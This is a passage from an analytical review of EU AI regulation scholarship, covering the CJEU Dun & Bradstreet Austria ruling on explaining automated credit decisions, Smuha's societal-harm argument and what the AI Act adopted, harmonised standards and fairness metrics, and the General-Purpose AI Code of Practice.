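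Warthon also wants the information to cover design and training. A face recognition system may fail to recognise a Black woman because its developers trained it mostly on white men, and a list of the factors in her case would not reveal that. But the public body using the system may not have this information, and large suppliers can dictate contract terms. Article 13 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to inform the organisations that use them, but not the people affected.

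The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified the right of access in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided on 27 February. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she needed much more, including the formula and the value she received for each factor. The expert also wanted her to see other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

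The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law excluded access as a rule whenever a trade secret was at stake, which national law may not do.

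The ruling supports Warthon's preference for case-by-case balancing and for letting a third party see confidential material. But it concerned a private firm's trade secrets. Governments can still argue that disclosure would harm the public interest, since Article 23 of the GDPR allows laws to restrict access where this is necessary and proportionate. Explaining how different data would have changed the result, as the Court suggested, also creates a problem for fraud detection. A person who learns that a lower declared rent would have avoided an investigation could declare a lower rent next time. The same information about age is much less risky, because people cannot easily change their recorded age. An authority should therefore justify secrecy separately for each factor.

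The requirement to describe what the company "actually applied" is also hard to reconcile with Slosser and Olsen's position. For decisions under Article 22, a good justification written afterwards would not satisfy the right of access if it misdescribed how the system had used the data. Their standard could still apply to the separate duty to give reasons in administrative law.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of most kinds of listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions in which a human takes a real part, which Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR may not cover.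 It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. Because the explanation informs one person about one decision, it does little to address Smith's concerns about suppliers and harm to groups.

### Refusal and public contestability

James and colleagues (2023), in *From access and transparency to refusal*, consider three responses to algorithmic governance. Access lets more people use digital systems and transparency lets them see how the systems work, but both can leave the decision to use a system unchallenged. Refusal challenges that decision, whether a person declines to take part or a community opposes the system's adoption. Refusal makes most sense when a system cannot do what its makers claim. For example, giving travellers a clear explanation of their scores does not make a border lie detector acceptable if it cannot detect lies.

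Refusing to use automated systems can hurt the people that refusal is meant to protect. Rejecting Brazil's software altogether would have left more families waiting for benefits, and a claimant who refuses alone may go without the money. One answer is to refuse particular uses collectively. Brazil could let software approve claims but allow only officials to deny them. That would keep the fastest approvals but send so many claims back to officials that it would work only with more staff.

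A society also needs a way to decide which uses to refuse. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) addresses this problem. According to Internet Policy Review's *News and Research articles on AI governance*, the paper explores the conditions for "public contestability", which it considers critical to aligning the use of AI with the public interest. Pamuk's *Beyond transparency*, published outside the journal, makes a related argument. It argues that both transparency and explanations of what would have changed a result can leave people dependent on others, and proposes designing explanations to help the public scrutinise power and assign responsibility.

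The Austrian and Brazilian cases suggest that public contestability requires someone outside the agency who can see patterns across many decisions, as Brazil's auditors could. It also requires a body with the power to stop or change the system, preferably before people depend on it. The Austrian authority acted before that point, whereas Brazil's auditors were examining software that had already refused many claims. Individuals who can challenge only decisions about themselves lack both the overview and the power. Nathalie Smuha's proposal for societal procedural rights is meant to fill this gap.

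## The EU AI Act: proposals, criticisms and influence

Five months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, Smuha (2021) argued in *Beyond the individual* that the proposal dealt almost only with harm to individuals and overlooked harm to society. Her article describes remedies that do not require an injured person to go to court, and the final Act contains some of them. Later articles in the journal discuss the technical standards that will give the Act much of its practical content, and the rules for general-purpose AI models.

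### Individual, collective and societal harm

Smuha defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and distinguishes three types by whose interest suffers. A single biased face recognition system can cause all of them:

- Individual harm. The system's bias leads to discrimination against a particular person of colour.
- Collective harm. The same thing happens to other people of colour, who may be strangers to one another. The collective harm is the sum of what they suffer.
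- Societal harm. Everyone has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, including people whom the system never scans.

Her other examples are the use of personal data to manipulate voters, which can damage democracy, and software that advises officials, which can damage the rule of law. An official who signs a decision should answer for its legality, but nobody really answers for it if the official cannot assess the software's advice or has such a backlog that checking it seems like a mere delay.

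One could object that an interest everyone shares is still an interest of individuals, so that societal harm is only collective harm to a very large group. Smuha treats it as a separate type, but her practical argument does not depend on this. Courts usually hear people who can show a violation of their own rights, and three problems keep such people away:

- The knowledge gap problem. People often do not know that a system has harmed them, or cannot prove it.
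- The threshold problem. The harm to one person may be too small to justify a lawsuit, even if the harm to society is large. Few people would go to court over a phone contract costing €10 a month, as the customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case did.
- The egocentrism problem. People may consent to a practice in exchange for a service, and not know or care what it does to others.

Article 80 of the GDPR lets some organisations complain on people's behalf, but they must still show that someone infringed a person's data protection rights. Societal harm also tends to build up slowly from many uses of a system. Software suppliers, officials and networks of agencies may each contribute a little, which makes it hard to hold any of them responsible.

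### Lessons from environmental law

Pollution raises similar difficulties. It can take years to show its effects, one factory may do little damage alone, and the victims may live in another country or not yet be born. EU law therefore does not leave the environment to individual lawsuits. Smuha draws on three of its mechanisms:

1. Public oversight. Authorities must assess projects likely to have significant environmental effects before approving them, and the public can take part.
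2. Public monitoring. The European Environment Agency collects and publishes independent information.
3. Procedural rights. Under the Aarhus Convention of 1998, people can request environmental information without giving a reason, comment on planned decisions, and challenge unlawful ones in court.

Applied to AI, the first mechanism would require a public body to publish an assessment of a system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law before buying or designing it, and to invite comments. An agency would then study the long-term effects of such systems on society. Anyone could request information about a system in public use, even one from a private supplier, and could challenge a decision to use it without having to show individual harm.

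Monitoring is the hardest of these to transfer. An agency can measure air pollution, but it has no similar way to measure the rule of law. Smuha acknowledges this and suggests breaking the concept into smaller elements, as the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index does. Such indices compare countries, however, and it would be hard to use them to measure how much one piece of software had contributed to a decline. The legal model has flaws too. In 2017 a UN committee found that the EU itself did not fully comply with the Aarhus rules on access to justice.

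### What the final Act adopted

Smuha welcomed the 2021 proposal's public enforcement, because national authorities with the power to impose fines would no longer have to wait for individuals to sue. But she thought it went too far in relying on those authorities alone. Citizens and civil society organisations had no right to complain to them, and the public could not see or comment on risk assessments. The final Act goes further on several points:

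| Proposed mechanism | Final Act | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment with public comment | Article 27 requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights | No duty to consult the public |
| Public information about systems | Articles 49 and 71 create a public register of most listed high-risk systems | Police, migration and border systems are in a closed section |
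| Independent monitoring of effects on society | Providers report serious incidents, and the Commission reviews the Act | No body has a duty to study slow, cumulative effects |
| Right to complain | Article 85 lets anyone complain about a suspected breach | No right to a decision |
| Access to court without individual harm | Approved consumer organisations can seek injunctions against companies | Does not reach public authorities |

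Article 27 applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks, the human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces most of the Act. Public authorities must also put a summary in the register. An employment service like Austria's would probably have to do all this, but it could leave job seekers out of the process, because only a non-binding recital suggests involving affected groups. The postponement of the high-risk duties also delays Article 27, so its practical effect is still unknown.

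The register would not help much with Smuha's main example. If police use a high-risk facial recognition system, its entry goes into the closed section, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.

Article 85 does more to address the threshold problem, since an organisation can complain about a system that has slightly harmed thousands of people. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) notes that any natural or legal person may file a complaint. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account, whereas under the GDPR a person can go to court if the data protection authority does not handle a complaint. A complaint under Article 85 must also concern a breach of the Act, so it cannot stop a system that complies with the Act but still damages society.

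The Act's concept of harm changed less than its procedures. The proposal would have banned certain manipulative systems only if they caused physical or psychological harm to a person, while the final ban also covers significant harm to groups. Emotion recognition, which the proposal mostly left off the high-risk list, is now on it, and the Act bans most uses of it at work and in schools. But the Commission can still add uses to the list only if they endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act comes closest to Smuha's idea of societal harm in its chapter on general-purpose models, where "systemic risk" includes negative effects on society as a whole.

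### How a harmonised standard is made

The Act states many of its requirements in general terms. A high-risk system must, for example, have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards are supposed to tell companies how to meet such requirements. In the peer-reviewed article *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024), the process runs as follows:

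1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. In 2023 it asked for AI standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data governance and human oversight.
2. Experts write the drafts in working groups. They come from companies, research institutes and public bodies, and join through national standards organisations that charge membership fees. The groups can also adopt international standards, which make up almost 33% of CEN's publications and 73% of CENELEC's.
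3. The standards body approves the draft. The Commission can send it back if it does not meet the request.
4. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows the standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The provider declares that the system complies and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. For most listed high-risk uses, no outside body checks this first. Companies may ignore the standards, but then they must show compliance in another way, which is usually slower and riskier. Gornet and Maxwell therefore consider the standards nearly compulsory in practice.

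The Court of Justice of the European Union has moved in the same direction. It held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In March 2024 it ruled that the Commission had to give two non-profit organisations access to four paywalled standards, because people may need them to check whether a product is lawful. The judgment left the standards' copyright in place, and it is unclear whether the Commission must publish all such standards or only release them on request.

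### Why fundamental rights fit the process badly

Gornet and Maxwell argue that a fairness standard cannot set a requirement in the way a safety standard can set the temperature that a component must withstand. It would have to choose one definition of fairness and then decide how much unfairness to allow. COMPAS, a US program that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes, treated Black people unfairly by one measure but satisfied another. Some fairness measures cannot be met at the same time, so choosing between them is a political or legal decision.

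An average error rate can hide differences between groups. Suppose one face recognition system has an error rate of 1% for three groups and 9% for a fourth, while another has 3% for all four. Both average 3%, but the first fails one group far more often. Comparing the best and worst groups would reveal the difference, although small changes in the test can alter the result of that comparison a great deal.

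Gornet and Maxwell conclude that standards should define measures, procedures and what companies disclose, and leave regulators and judges to decide what is acceptable. A fairness threshold would amount to a permitted level of discrimination, and a company could stop improving its system once it was "fair enough". But a threshold can also serve as a warning. As a rule of thumb, US employment regulators treat a group's selection rate as a sign of possible discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Meeting that threshold does not prove that an employer acted lawfully. A European standard could use a threshold in the same way, provided that meeting it did not create a presumption of conformity.

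Industry is the largest group in international standards work. The people affected by AI have no formal role, and consumer associations have no official right to take part in the international bodies whose texts Europe often adopts. Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. Gornet and Maxwell note that neither Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard.

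The work has also taken longer than planned. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the first draft written for the Act, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October of that year. That same month, CEN and CENELEC decided that the most delayed standards could be published after a successful first vote, without a second. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. In the preprint *Regulation through standardisation*, Gornet (2024) had warned that the tight schedule would probably increase industrial and international influence on the standards. Dropping the second vote gives critics one fewer chance to object, though it does not prove that this influence has grown.

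### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act's risk tiers depend on what a system is for, so they are a poor fit for a model that can write code, summarise a medical record or draft a political message. Gstrein and colleagues explain that legislators therefore gave general-purpose models their own chapter. Providers must publish a summary of the training content, adopt a copyright policy, give technical information to companies that build on the model, and supply documentation to authorities on request. Free and open-source models are exempt from the last two duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

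The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Providers of these models must also test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Commission and its AI Office enforce this chapter of the Act, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

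The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Under that chapter, a company writes a safety framework, sets its own criteria for acceptable systemic risk, evaluates the model, and releases it only if the remaining risk meets those criteria. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model. Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act.

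Gornet and Maxwell wanted regulators and judges to decide which risks to fundamental rights are acceptable. But for the most powerful models, the Code lets the company first set its own criteria for acceptable systemic risk. How much this matters depends on whether the AI Office is willing and able to reject those criteria.

### A global benchmark or Silicon Valley's ideas

Two peer-reviewed articles disagree on what kind of achievement the Act is. Gstrein and colleagues see a shift from reactive to proactive governance and think the Act could become a global benchmark. Its definition of AI closely follows that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, which could make international cooperation easier. But they have three main doubts:

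- Enforcement. National authorities differ in skill and priorities. Ireland's data protection authority, for instance, drew heavy criticism for being too cautious with the US technology companies based there.
- Legitimacy. Officials will settle many details that elected legislators left open. When the Commission phased out traditional light bulbs under a broad directive, many citizens were angry to learn who had made the decision.
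- Future-proofing. Nobody knows how general-purpose AI will develop, and the definition of AI is in the main text of the Act, where only a new legislative procedure can change it.

They also doubt that the GDPR's worldwide influence is a good guide to the AI Act's. Data protection law had developed since the 1970s, whereas the EU wrote its AI rules while the technology was changing quickly. The EU also had less weight in AI than the United States or China.

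Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, reject the view that the EU is a strong regulator. They looked for technosolutionism, the habit of treating social problems as technical ones, in the 2019 ethics guidelines by the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, the AI Act and the Code of Practice. They read each document closely and coded passages on eight dimensions: the desired future, geopolitics, the justification for acting, who is responsible, whether AI is a problem or a solution, related policy issues, risks, and the function given to AI.

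They found that the approach narrowed gradually from the guidelines to the Act to the Code. The guidelines treat ethics as a continuing discussion that should include the public, and they cover social and environmental well-being. The Act concentrates on managing risks so that society can enjoy AI's benefits. In the Code, trust comes mainly from documents, tests and reports that the companies produce themselves. Oleart and Flores Moleón argue that this makes large technology firms partners in their own regulation, and that the phrase "human-centric" hides conflicts between those firms and everyone else, including the low-paid workers who label training data.

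The findings on the Code are the most convincing, because it does assign much of the risk assessment to providers. Other parts of the argument are weaker. Oleart and Flores Moleón concede that the three documents are not equivalent. Ethics guidelines have room to discuss open questions, while a compliance code has to set out what companies must do, so some of the narrowing would appear whatever the EU believed. They also emphasise that the Act never names the big technology companies, but laws normally regulate categories such as "providers" rather than named firms. They say that the Code leaves out AI's environmental impact, although its documentation form covers a model's energy use. The wording of a law also cannot show who shaped it, so they rely on other research into lobbying for evidence of that.

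The two articles do not necessarily conflict, since a law could become a global benchmark and spread a model that gives companies too much power. Two other contributions from 2024 question the Act's design more directly. Balayn and Gürses would focus regulation on the production environments in which companies build and run software rather than on finished AI systems. Araszkiewicz and co-authors find the Act too rule-based to balance innovation and regulation well.

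### Evidence of influence on the Act

Most of this work came too late to affect the 2024 text. The EU published the Act on 12 July 2024, four days before Gornet and Maxwell's article appeared and about three weeks before Gstrein and colleagues' did. These articles could still influence standards, guidance and amendments. Smuha's article came early enough to affect the text, as did Helberger and Diakopoulos's article on ChatGPT, which the journal published in 2023 while Parliament was still working on its position.

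The best-documented influence is that of the High-Level Expert Group. Recital 27 of the Act names the group's 2019 guidelines, and the Commission stated that they had inspired the proposal's main requirements. At least two of the journal's authors worked with the group. Smuha coordinated it as a Commission official, and Fredrik Heintz, co-author of the journal's 2020 article on transparency, was a member. Both articles appeared after the guidelines, so although people who shaped EU policy also wrote for the journal, this is not evidence that their articles shaped the policy.

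The evidence of influence on the Act's articles is mostly resemblance. Article 27 resembles the impact assessment Smuha proposed, but she was one of several people asking for something similar. A Council of Europe committee had already discussed AI's effects on democracy and the rule of law in 2020, and she cites its work. Gornet and Maxwell trace the assessment in Article 27 to amendments that Parliament adopted in 2023, and cite earlier criticism by the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute. Article 27 also leaves out democracy and the rule of law, the part of Smuha's proposed assessment closest to her main argument. The GDPR is an obvious model for the right to complain, and the separate chapter on general-purpose models followed a wide public debate about ChatGPT.

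EU laws do not cite academic articles, so the text of the Act cannot show whether an article influenced it. A citation in a Commission impact assessment, a parliamentary briefing or a national agency's report would be better evidence, though an official might have cited the article without adopting its ideas. The evidence would be stronger if a draft changed after officials or legislators discussed a particular proposal, and a record showed where the proposal came from.

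Research may also reach policymakers in ways that leave few such records. Oduro, Marwick and colleagues examined two cases in *Troubling translation* (2025) and found that bringing research into AI governance depends on meaningful relationships as well as "translating" findings into policy language, according to Internet Policy Review's *News and Research articles on Policy translation*. Smuha's career fits this account. She had worked inside the Commission before she wrote her article, and in 2021 she and several colleagues wrote a direct response to the Commission's proposal. If her ideas reached the people drafting the Act, the journal was only one of several possible routes.
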